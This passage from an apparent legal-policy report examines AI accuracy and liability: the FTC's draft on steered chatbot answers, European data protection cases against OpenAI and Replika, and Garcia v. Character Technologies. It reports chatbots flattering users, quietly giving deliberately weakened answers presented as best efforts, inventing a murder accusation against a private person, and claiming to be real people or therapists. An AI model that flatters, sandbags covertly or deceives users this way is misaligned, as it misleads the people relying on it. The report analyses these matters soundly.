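The line between an error and a design choice is not very clear, though. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), pointed out that developers have to decide when a model should guess and when it should express uncertainty. A model that guesses more often answers more questions but also gets more wrong. If Anna's company found that customers preferred confident answers and trained the model to guess, her wrong dose would result partly from the aim of keeping customers happy, which she didn't know about. The draft's reasoning seems to cover this case, although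 it is far from the FTC's examples.

Flattery raises a similar difficulty. ZwillGen noted that models drift towards telling users what they want to hear, because users prefer validation. A developer who trains this tendency away could be overriding what users want or giving them more accurate answers, depending on how the users' objective is described. The draft is about deliberate steering, so an aim that a model picked up by accident in training would presumably count as a technical limitation, unless the company discovered it and did not disclose it.

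### What a company would have to disclose

Under the draft, a company can avoid liability by telling users that its system puts certain aims ahead of what they ask for, but disclosing this in the terms of service is not enough. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the notice must also be more prominent and persistent the more those aims conflict with what users expect. The law firm Steptoe observed in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* that the draft gives few other details.

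Most chatbot companies already warn users about mistakes. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, collected warnings from six of them, including OpenAI's statement that "accuracy will never reach 100%". It argued that these specific warnings would probably outweigh the vague slogans the FTC had quoted. This is a good reply to the claim that the companies promised perfection, but a poor one to a complaint about steering, because a warning that a model makes mistakes doesn't tell users whether the company has deliberately skewed its answers.

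### Why the draft names Colorado

Colorado passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination" in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. Later that month the court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the law. In May the legislature replaced it with a version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The FTC's draft still discusses duties under the repealed law, as IAPP's *A View from DC* noted, and a footnote adds that the replacement "poses many of the same concerns".

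The FTC is concerned that AI companies may be liable when their customers' use of a system leads to discriminatory outcomes. Suppose a model predicts which tenants will miss their rent, and one ethnic group gets worse scores on average. To avoid liability in Colorado, the developer narrows the gap but keeps selling the scores to landlords as the most accurate available. If the adjustment made the predictions worse, the landlords could reasonably complain about that claim.

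But an adjustment like this can also make predictions better. ZwillGen gave the example of early facial recognition systems, which were trained mostly on white men's faces and worked worse for everyone else. The ACLU (2026) described a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, which has little to do with who is qualified. Closing a gap between groups' scores corrects an error when the data are poor or the model measures the wrong thing, but it reduces accuracy somewhat when the groups really do miss rent at different rates. A state may still consider that loss worthwhile. The FTC wrote as if such a loss were typical and offered no evidence that Colorado's law would cause one.

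### Whether a policy statement can preempt state law

The FTC Act has no clause that displaces state law, so the draft relies on implied preemption. Courts recognise this in two main forms.

Field preemption applies where Congress has regulated an area so thoroughly that it left the states no room to regulate. The FTC cited *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.*, a Supreme Court case about natural gas that did not involve the FTC Act. ICLE pointed out that courts have never read the act as preempting the whole field of consumer protection, where state statutes have operated beside it for decades.

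Conflict preemption applies where nobody can obey both the federal and the state law, or where the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. ICLE's example is *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing*, in which federal rules stopped generic drug makers from changing their labels on their own, while state law held them liable for not changing them.

It is hard to dispute the FTC draft's claim that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts with Section 5's express purpose", but Colorado's law doesn't require anyone to deceive. Sayyed noticed that the FTC's own rule on disclosure removes the conflict. The developer in the tenant example can comply with both laws by adjusting its scores and telling landlords that it has done so. It might lose some sales by telling them, but in his view a burden of that kind isn't enough for preemption.

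Even a better argument would have to succeed in court. A policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, as the law firm BCLP wrote in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). The Supreme Court gave limited weight to an agency's opinion about preemption in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), and since 2024 courts have interpreted federal statutes without deferring to agencies. To make a binding rule for the whole industry, the FTC has to go through a slow procedure with advance notice, hearings and judicial review. The executive order does not change this, because a president cannot amend the FTC Act.

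The FTC can properly say that a company that misleads consumers can't excuse itself by pointing to a state law. Sayyed recommended replacing the whole preemption discussion with that point, and ICLE thought a clear explanation of it could be useful.

### Free speech

Groups that often disagree about regulation objected to the draft. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, accused the FTC of making itself an arbiter of truth. Cato noted that the agency had used a similar argument in February 2026, when it warned Apple that the selection of stories in Apple News could deceive users.

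Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), asked the FTC to imagine the same policy for newspapers. In their example, an agency declares that newspapers have promised to report the truth and that readers rely on that promise. Any paper that puts an undisclosed ideology first must then change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer that satisfies the agency. The groups also warned that a later Commission could use the same power on answers about climate science or vaccine safety. Later Commissions may follow the White House more closely than past ones did, because the Supreme Court allowed the president to fire FTC commissioners without cause in the week of the proposal, as Retail & Consumer Products Law's *FTC Blog Updates (June 29-July 3, 2026)* reported.

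The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Supreme Court said that social media platforms express themselves when they choose what to show, and that the government may not correct the balance of views. The critics argue that training a model involves a similar choice. They may well be right, but the Court did not decide this, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that AI raises open questions. The Constitution leaves governments free to punish commercial fraud.

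Much therefore depends on whether the FTC is judging a company's advertising or its chatbot's answers. If a company says that no sponsor influences its chatbot and a sponsor does, the FTC can prove the claim false without taking a position on arthritis drugs. If the FTC has to decide which account of a historical injustice is accurate, it is doing what the newspaper example warns about. The draft's examples are mostly of this second, political kind, and they all lean the same way, with "equity" and "left-wing ideology" presented as hidden aims. This makes it easier for a company to argue in court that the FTC objects to its opinions.

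Requiring disclosure does not completely solve this problem. The government can require businesses to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. Sayyed thought a requirement to give a factual notice about a system's aims would survive a legal challenge, but that the FTC would have legal difficulty if it made companies describe their own design as ideological.

The ACLU distinguished speech, such as a poem or an essay, from decisions about people, such as rejecting a tenant or a job applicant, which are conduct. States have long banned discrimination in such decisions. In the ACLU's view, the FTC has the Constitution backwards in Colorado's case, because the state is regulating conduct while the FTC is proposing to regulate speech.

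### Evidence and the meaning of accuracy

Sayyed's objections rest mostly on the FTC's own rules. When an advertisement doesn't plainly imply a claim, the 1983 letter on deception requires outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers understand it that way. The FTC instead inferred one promise for the whole industry from several companies' slogans. The 90 percent figure shows that people rely on answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about a model's training. People might expect a model to balance accuracy against safety, tone and the law. The draft acknowledges that AI systems usually pursue several aims at once, and that this is often what consumers expect.

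There is even less evidence that companies secretly distort facts. According to Sayyed, the only evidence is one Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks. About six months earlier, the same two commissioners had cancelled the Rytr order partly because the complaint didn't identify any false review in use. The FTC could collect proper evidence by ordering companies to report on how they train their models, as it did in its inquiry into companion chatbots.

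The draft also doesn't define "accuracy", which would be hard to define for many questions. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three listed Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Google's Gemini added Henry Ford. No regulator could say which list a company had "steered" away from the best answer. There is also no unsteered chatbot to compare them with, because a newly trained model only continues text, and developers make it answer questions by training it on which answers people prefer.

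This is less of a problem for Anna, because methotrexate has a correct dosing schedule. Sayyed suggested limiting the theory to things an outsider can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or followed a constraint the company had announced. The theory would still cover the sponsored drug recommendation if the company had said it took no payments. It would lose most of its political uses and some good cases where a company had said nothing specific.

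### Refusals of dangerous requests

Taken literally, the FTC's argument applies to safety training as much as to ideology. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the model could give a useful answer, but its developer has trained it to refuse. The company advertises a tool that does its best for the user, but for this request it has put another aim first.

The FTC anticipated this objection in a footnote, which says that reasonable consumers would not expect a system to produce content that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment". The footnote also exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity. Sayyed replied that these exemptions may be good policy but don't follow from the theory. An undisclosed safety rule keeps a user from getting what she asked for, just as an undisclosed political rule does.

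The FTC could give a better answer than its footnote by pointing out that an open refusal doesn't mislead users, who can see that the model has declined and can look elsewhere. A model that quietly holds back is a harder case. If it gives a deliberately vague reply about toxins and presents this as its best effort, the user is misled about what she received. The footnote may not help the developer here, because much dangerous information, including textbook chemistry, is lawful to publish, and biology and chemistry have no exemption like the one for cybersecurity.

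Developers could avoid the problem by refusing openly every time, which would be better for most users. Someone who asks about a medicine overdose, for example, is better off knowing that the answer is incomplete. But a developer worried about weapons has a reason not to mark exactly where the weaker answers begin, because a determined attacker could use the marks to get around the limits. Honest users would learn what they need to know from a general notice that the system limits some answers about weapons and dangerous biology, and the notice would reveal little to attackers.

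It is unclear whether the FTC would consider such a notice prominent enough. Developers publish their rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, bars ChatGPT from contributing to extremist agendas that promote violence. But few users read such documents, so on a strict reading they might be no better as notice than terms of service. Sayyed asked the FTC to state that safety training and refusals are lawful when they match a company's disclosed policies. Without that change, a developer that quietly limits lawful but dangerous answers would have to rely on the FTC choosing not to sue.

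## ChatGPT and Replika under European data protection law

A European data protection authority can act against a chatbot much faster than the FTC can. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante had only just begun to investigate, and it used its power under the GDPR to restrict data processing temporarily.

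### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The case started with a bug. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations instead of their own. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, its later decision on the case, the bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 people in Italy. The Garante learned of this from the press and soon had four wider concerns:

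- OpenAI had not properly told people what it did with their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data it had collected.
- It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- Some of ChatGPT's answers about people were false.
- It did not check users' ages, although it said the service was for people over 13.

The order did not require OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, but the company could hardly offer it in Italy without using Italians' data. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* then set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before the service could return. The table groups the conditions and shows what OpenAI reported doing in response.

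| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains on their data | Published a notice about training and linked its privacy policy at sign-up |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | Offered an online form, and a way for users to keep their chats out of training |
| Correct false data about people, or erase the data if correction is technically impossible | Said it was still researching correction, and took requests by email or through the form |
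| Rely on consent or legitimate interest, not on a contract, to train on users' data | Chose legitimate interest |
| Shut out minors by declared age, then introduce real age checks | Asked for a date of birth, and later hired an outside firm, Yoti, to verify ages |
| Agree an information campaign with the Garante and run it in the main Italian media | Placed a newspaper interview and advertisements without the Garante's agreement |

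ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. By then OpenAI had also extended the training opt-out to users across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. These were real changes, and the prospect of fines years later would probably not have produced them in a month.

But OpenAI did not do everything the Garante had asked. Its age gate let in 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had consented. It reported research and a contact form for correcting false statements, but no working method.

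### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT came back. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It was the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI had:

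- failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach
- failed to show that it had identified a legal basis before it began training
- given people inadequate information
- lacked age checks
- failed to run the campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023

The Garante's finding on legal basis concerned when OpenAI had done its legal analysis. OpenAI said it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, without expecting a major consumer service, and that the GDPR had not applied to it before the launch. It began documenting its legitimate interest in January 2023 and had a draft by 24 February. The Garante objected that training had begun long before the launch and that a company must choose its legal basis first. It did not accept OpenAI's two documents as proof, because one was undated and the other did not show an assessment before the launch. Even if the fine had survived, other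 developers would have learned mainly to do their legal analysis earlier, and the case would still have left open whether a legitimate interest can justify training on millions of people's data.

False answers were one of the Garante's original concerns, but the violations that OpenAI challenged in court do not include a breach of the duty of accuracy.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, accepted the first ground and annulled the whole decision, including the campaign, because the wrong country had imposed the fine.

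Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across the EU normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act. It formed an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. The Garante had already charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024 but did not adopt its decision until November.

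The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 2024, and it sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has reached a final decision. The court also objected on practical grounds that, if competence depended on whether a violation was continuing, a judge would have to examine the violation before deciding which authority had competence over it.

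*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the court treated the other nine grounds as absorbed by the first. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. In Italy, such a judgment can be appealed only to the Court of Cassation, on points of law.

The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga criticised the outcome in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The court's rule is clear and prevents two authorities from fining a company for the same violation, but it also lets a company under investigation change its regulator by opening an office. OpenAI said it had been working on the Irish subsidiary before the bug, so it may not have changed regulators on purpose. Another company could do so deliberately, and the Garante's best protection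 would be to decide its cases faster.

### Replika

In February 2023, eight weeks before its order against ChatGPT, the Garante blocked Replika, a chatbot made by the US company Luka. Replika lets users design a virtual companion and talk to it as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. Luka advertised it as good for people's mood. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile people. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it did not cut off users who said they were minors. Reviewers had reported sexually inappropriate replies.

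The GDPR has no rule about what a chatbot may say to children, so the Garante objected to Luka's legal basis for using their data. A company may use data that it needs to perform a contract with the user, but children in Italy cannot validly enter into a contract for such a service. Luka therefore could not rely on this basis and was using children's data unlawfully, regardless of what its chatbot told them.

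The Garante suspended the block in June 2023 on conditions that included age checks. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that in February 2023 the company had not identified a legal basis for processing Replika users' data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no age checks although it claimed to exclude minors. The age checks Luka had added since then were still deficient, so the Garante ordered it to fix them. It also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

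The charges against Luka closely resemble those against OpenAI, but the Garante could decide this case itself because the GDPR's one-stop shop applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU. The case also shows the limits of a legal-basis argument, since Luka could meet most of the Garante's objections with reliable age checks, a valid legal basis and a better privacy policy, and still offer adults the same conversations.

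### The noyb complaints

None of the Italian decisions established what a company must do when its chatbot makes a false statement. The Vienna-based campaign group noyb has tried to resolve this question through two complaints against OpenAI.

The privacy group noyb filed its first complaint about ChatGPT in Austria in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the date, or block it without also blocking other answers about the person. The complaint also concerned OpenAI's failure to tell the person what data it held.

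The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed in Norway, involved a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime. But ChatGPT got his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children right, and the age gap it gave between the two boys was close to the real one. A neighbour who read the answer would have recognised the family and might have believed the rest.

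OpenAI replied to Holmen's complaint with a standard text. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to fine the company and to order it to delete the output and "fine-tune" its model (train it further) so that it gives accurate results about him. OpenAI warns users that answers may not accurately reflect real people, which noyb treats as an admission that the model cannot comply with the GDPR. This goes a little too far, since the regulation requires "every reasonable step", not perfection. However, a task force of the European Data Protection Board concluded in 2024 that such notices help with transparency but do not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

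Whether that duty applies at all is also disputed. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, argues that an invented statement about a real person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. Under that test, a crime story about Holmen written at a user's request would be fiction. Holmen's own case is strong because he asked for facts and the answer looked like a news summary.

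noyb tried to keep the complaint out of Ireland, where it accuses the DPC of "protection by inaction". It named only OpenAI's US company and argued that the Dublin office made no decisions about the model, pointing out that LinkedIn showed just 22 employees there, mostly in sales and customer support. This did not work. By June 2025 the DPC had become the lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing. The Austrian complaint went to Ireland too, as noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records. It was still pending in October 2026, after almost two and a half years.

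### Why one false sentence is hard to correct

The model put the story about Holmen together word by word when he asked his question. OpenAI can delete the saved conversation, but there is no stored article to remove, as there would be at a newspaper. The training data probably contained very little about him, but they did contain a lot about Norwegians whose full names appear in the press, often in connection with crimes. The 21-year sentence in the story is Norway's usual maximum. Those texts made the false story a likely continuation. The same numerical settings that produced it also help the model write correctly about real trials.

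OpenAI has several ways to respond, and each has a drawback.

**It can filter the output.** A separate program checks each answer and blocks any that contains Holmen's name. This is cheap and works within hours, but the model stays the same, and a user who describes him without naming him may get around the filter. The filter also blocks answers about other people with the same name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it was about to write certain names. One was that of Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board who had asked OpenAI to remove his data. Another was David Mayer, which many people share.

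**OpenAI can train the model further** on correct answers about Holmen until it stops producing the false one. The change may not carry over to differently worded questions, and it can disrupt answers about other subjects. OpenAI would also need accurate information about a private person, which is an odd requirement to impose for the sake of data protection.

**It can let the model search the web.** An answer based on pages the model has just retrieved is less likely to be invented. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, the false claims about Holmen apparently stopped after OpenAI added search, but he and noyb still worry that the model retains them. It might repeat them when run without search.

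OpenAI can train a new model without Holmen's data. This is the closest equivalent to deleting a record, but a full training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and no company will repeat it for each complaint. Retraining would also not help Holmen. No source had said that he was a murderer, so there is no false text to leave out, and a model trained on less text about him might produce more false claims.

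Whichever method OpenAI chose, it would then have to test the result. By the arithmetic from the Pieces case, it would have to ask "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" about 300 times without getting a false accusation to be 95 percent confident that the rate of false accusations is below 1 percent. That test would cover only one question in one language, so OpenAI would learn little from it about how ChatGPT responds when someone asks for a list of notorious crimes in Trondheim.

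### What regulators have accepted

The Garante anticipated part of this problem in April 2023, when it allowed OpenAI to erase personal data that it could not correct. In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for example by fine-tuning, and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether. Keeping information out of the answers hides it from users but does not erase it from the model.

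The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a similar outcome in Ireland. In June 2023 a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used for training. OpenAI said it does not index its training data by person, so it can search for a specific identifier such as an email address but cannot find every passage about someone. It did not find this person's email address. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on anything from their account.

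The DPC asked whether the person was satisfied, got no reply and closed the case in May 2025, almost two years after the original request. A settlement like this sets no precedent, and the complaint was about access to data, not a false statement. It does suggest that OpenAI can offer, and the DPC will accept, a remedy that leaves existing models unchanged and excludes from later ones any information the company can match to a verified identifier.

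That is a reasonable compromise for somebody who wants their email address kept out of training. It would do little for Dr. Brandt, because the endorsement falsely attributed to her may not come from text that contains her email address. A filter that blocks medical recommendations in her name would help her much more than a promise about future training, provided it also catches answers that identify her only as "a leading Berlin rheumatologist".

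### When a model itself contains personal data

Regulators also disagree about whether Dr. Brandt's rights apply to the model itself or only to its answers. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the view that a language model stores no personal data, because it contains only numerical relationships between fragments of words. On that view, she could object to an answer but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board partly disagreed in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted that December at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

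The board wrote that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must look at each model. To count as anonymous, it has to pass two tests:

1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
2. The likelihood of obtaining such data by asking the model questions, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant too.

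Both tests cover all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If Dr. Brandt's home address appeared on many web pages, and the model completes it when a user types the first half of her entry in an old directory, the model contains personal data. If the model has only learned from thousands of articles that rheumatologists prescribe methotrexate, that knowledge isn't about any particular person. The company has to document why it thinks its model passes, including how it chose and filtered its sources and how well the model resisted known methods of extracting training data. The board did not say what number counts as "insignificant". Large models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, so a general chatbot would probably have trouble passing.

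These tests fit Holmen's case badly. They check whether training data can be recovered from the model, but the training data did not include a claim that he had killed anyone. A model could pass both tests and still invent the murders. The GDPR would apply to that answer too, because the board said that the law covers any personal data a company processes when running a model, even if the model itself is anonymous. Holmen can therefore complain about what the model wrote without proving that the model "contains" his data.

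The opinion matters more when a company trained its model unlawfully, which is roughly what the Garante had alleged against OpenAI. The board distinguished three situations:

- **The developer runs the model itself, and the model contains personal data.** The authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the use unlawful. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, the earlier violation counts in the balance.
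- **Another company runs the model.** That company must check, as far as is appropriate, whether the developer trained it lawfully. A court's or authority's finding of a violation would be an obvious warning.
- **The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training does not affect it. It still applies to new personal data, such as users' conversations.

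An authority can respond to unlawful training with a fine or a temporary restriction. It can also order the company to erase the unlawfully used data or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. Losing a model could cost a large developer far more than €15 million. The third situation gives companies a good reason to remove personal data from their models, but it also lets them keep products they could not have built lawfully.

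Opinions like this one guide the national authorities but do not bind the courts. Italy's case against OpenAI could have been an early test of the consequences of training a model without a valid legal basis, but the Rome judgment ended the case before any judge reached that question.

### Grok and the proposed changes to the GDPR

The DPC is the lead regulator for most large technology companies because they have their EU headquarters in Ireland. It has acted fastest in the case of xAI's chatbot Grok. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. X made this commitment permanent in September, and the DPC ended the court case. As with ChatGPT in Italy, the threat of an immediate stop led the company to change its practices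 before any finding of a violation.

The slower proceedings have produced much less. In April 2025, the DPC opened an inquiry into the training of Grok on public posts. It opened a second in February 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. It does not seem to have decided either inquiry. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the group's cases, still showed eight complaints against X as pending in October 2026. It marked six of the group's eleven complaints against Meta as lost and the other five as pending.

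The second Grok inquiry is more relevant to the duty of accuracy. A fake nude image, much like the story about Holmen, is false information about an identifiable person, and the people in the images are easier to identify than most people in a text. If the DPC says what a company must do to prevent such images, its reasoning could also apply to false statements that a language model invents about people.

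The law may change before these cases end. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object. EU governments were still negotiating in September 2026, when noyb's *AI* reported on a leaked draft from Ireland, which chairs their meetings in the second half of the year. According to noyb, which opposes the draft, it would put AI companies' interest in profit above people's fundamental rights. Even the Commission's version would weaken the legal-basis charge that the Garante brought against both OpenAI and Luka, but it would not change the duty of accuracy, so Holmen's complaint would be largely unaffected.

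### How far data protection law reaches

The temporary order is the most effective measure in this record. The Cross-Border Data Forum contrasted the quick changes the 2023 block brought about with the "near-total absence of formal enforcement" since. It named one exception, the Garante's continuing ban on DeepSeek, which is separate from the competition authority's case about hallucination warnings.

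The Rome judgment limits the use of such orders, but the Tribunale di Roma noted that a national authority other than the lead one may still take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The GDPR limits these measures to three months and to the authority's own territory. Italy could therefore still temporarily block a chatbot whose maker has a Dublin office, but it would depend on Ireland or the European Data Protection Board for a permanent measure.

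Data protection authorities have some ground to investigate nearly every chatbot, because users' accounts and conversations are personal data. But the changes they can demand are much more limited. None of the changes that brought ChatGPT back to Italy concerned the quality of its answers about medicine, law or any subject other than people. If an authority had blocked the chatbot over a faulty privacy notice, the block would have protected Anna from the wrong methotrexate dose only until the company corrected the notice.

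## Garcia v. Character Technologies: whether a chatbot is a product or speech

If courts accept that a chatbot is a product, US product liability law could cover what a companion chatbot says to a child, which is part of what the GDPR left out in the Replika case. The first major ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in May 2025, after Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued over her son's death. In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of her claims go ahead.

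Judge Anne Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a US court takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they plausibly amount to a legal wrong. Garcia had not yet proved her allegations, and the defendants had not yet had a chance to rebut them with evidence.

### The allegations and the claims

The Character.AI app lets users talk to "Characters", chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded its maker, Character Technologies, in November 2021. They had developed a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google, but Google declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

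Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using the app in April 2023, aged 14. He talked mostly to Characters modelled on a television series and became deeply attached to one of them. Garcia alleged that he grew withdrawn and did worse at school, and that his therapist did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google for wrongful death on several grounds. The table shows the main dispute over each and how Conway ruled.

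| Claim | Main dispute | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a design defect | Is the app a product? | Goes ahead where the harm comes from the app's design |
| Failure to warn | Must Garcia allege that she usually heeded warnings? | Goes ahead, because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app |
| Negligence | Did the defendants owe Sewell a duty of care? | Goes ahead |
| Negligence per se (negligence shown by breach of a statute) | Did some chats break a Florida law that protects minors from sexual conduct online? | Goes ahead, because neither side had argued the point in any detail |
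| Florida's unfair and deceptive practices law | Did the deception affect Sewell himself? | Goes ahead |
| Unjust enrichment | Was access to the app a fair exchange for his fees and data? | Goes ahead |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Was the conduct outrageous, and did the defendants direct it at Garcia? | Conway dismissed it |

The negligence claim matters because it does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product. Garcia argued that the company had taken on a special duty towards Sewell through its control of the app, but Conway found no authority for that. She relied instead on a general Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. That rule is not limited to children or companion chatbots.

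The ruling on the deception claim was also new. Garcia alleged that many Characters claimed to be real people and that some claimed to be licensed therapists. Conway accepted these as examples of deceptive conduct by the defendants, although a model had generated the Characters' claims to be real people in conversation. This would help Anna argue that the invented recommendation from Dr. Brandt was the company's own misrepresentation. But Conway did not discuss the Florida statute's exclusion of claims for personal injury or death. The defendants had argued only that the deception had not affected Sewell.

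### Where design ends and expression begins

A strict liability claim in Florida requires a "product", and the legal text its courts follow gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have mostly refused to treat words, images and ideas as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired an attack on her son. The court rejected her product liability claim because the harm came from the game's expressive content.

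Software can still be a product when the claim is not about its content. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked.

Conway divided Garcia's allegations in the same way. The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave Characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from such defects rather than from ideas or expression within it.

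Conway's ruling on products is narrower than some descriptions of it. Garcia's lawyers wrote in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the core issue was whether the language model itself is a defective product. The ruling concerned the app, and Conway did not find that anything was defective.

The judge's explanation of how the design led to the harm is the least convincing part of the ruling. She wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". But every harmful conversation with a chatbot depends on how somebody built the software, so a loose reading of her reasoning would turn every complaint about words into a complaint about design. The Lyft case avoids this difficulty because a notification can distract a driver regardless of its content, whereas Sewell's attachment depended on the meaning of what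 he read.

At trial, Garcia would have had to show what difference each feature would have made. An age check seems the easiest to argue, but the app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024. A check that enforced that limit would have admitted a 14-year-old, so she would also have had to show that the limit was too low or that minors needed a different version. For a reporting button, she would have had to show that somebody would have used it.

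The human mannerisms are easier to connect to Sewell's attachment, but harder to classify as product or speech. The dots that imitate typing are part of the interface. "Uhm" and a Character's claim to be human are text, though the company could remove both without restricting what users talk about.

Anna's claim about the missing dose check would be less secure than one about age checks, because a court would have to find the chatbot's answer wrong before it could conclude that the check would have helped.

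### What Conway decided about free speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, barred every claim. Conway addressed this argument in two steps in her order.

The judge first agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. Courts often let sellers defend their customers' rights. In 1976, for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge a law that stopped young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer.

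The company then had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared Characters with the computer-controlled figures in video games and with people on social media. Conway replied that the company had to explain *how* they were similar, and that the defendants had not said why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. In her view, speech has to be expressive, meaning that it communicates ideas.

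Conway drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which contrasted an algorithm that carries out a person's decision to exclude a message with an AI tool that is left to determine what counts as hateful. With the AI tool, it is less clear that any human has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI resembled the AI tool, and said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at this stage.

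She therefore left open whether chatbot output is speech. The defendants could have argued again that it is, using evidence about, for instance, how their staff shaped the Characters. The ruling does not bind other judges. Even a finding that the output is speech would not have automatically ended the case, because the Constitution leaves some speech unprotected and allows some regulation of the rest.

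The two steps are also in tension. Barrett had reason to look for a human choice, because she was writing about whether a platform expresses itself. But Conway had just allowed a defence based on the users' rights, and users can get ideas from a text whoever or whatever wrote it. Conway's best answer would be that a right to receive speech requires speech to receive. That does not explain why speech needs a human choice behind it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

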